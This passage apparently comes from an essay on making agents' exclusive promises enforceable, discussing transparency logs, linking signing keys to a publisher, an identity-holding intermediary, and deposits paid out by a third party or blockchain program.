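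The publisher could also register the promises in two honestly run logs. Using several logs makes certificates safer, but shops that rely on exclusive promises have to search every log or agree on one that counts. They also need to know when two signing keys belong to the same publisher. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold agents' legal identities and reveal them when necessary, but the shops would need this information before accepting a promise, not only after a dispute.

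A log can reveal a conflicting promise but cannot compensate the bookshop. To provide compensation, the publisher could place a deposit with a third party, who would pay it to the shop if a conflicting entry appeared. A program on a blockchain could make the payment automatically if it could read the entries. If the publisher delivered books to the rival without promising them, the program would need a reliable source of information about events outside the blockchain to detect the delivery.
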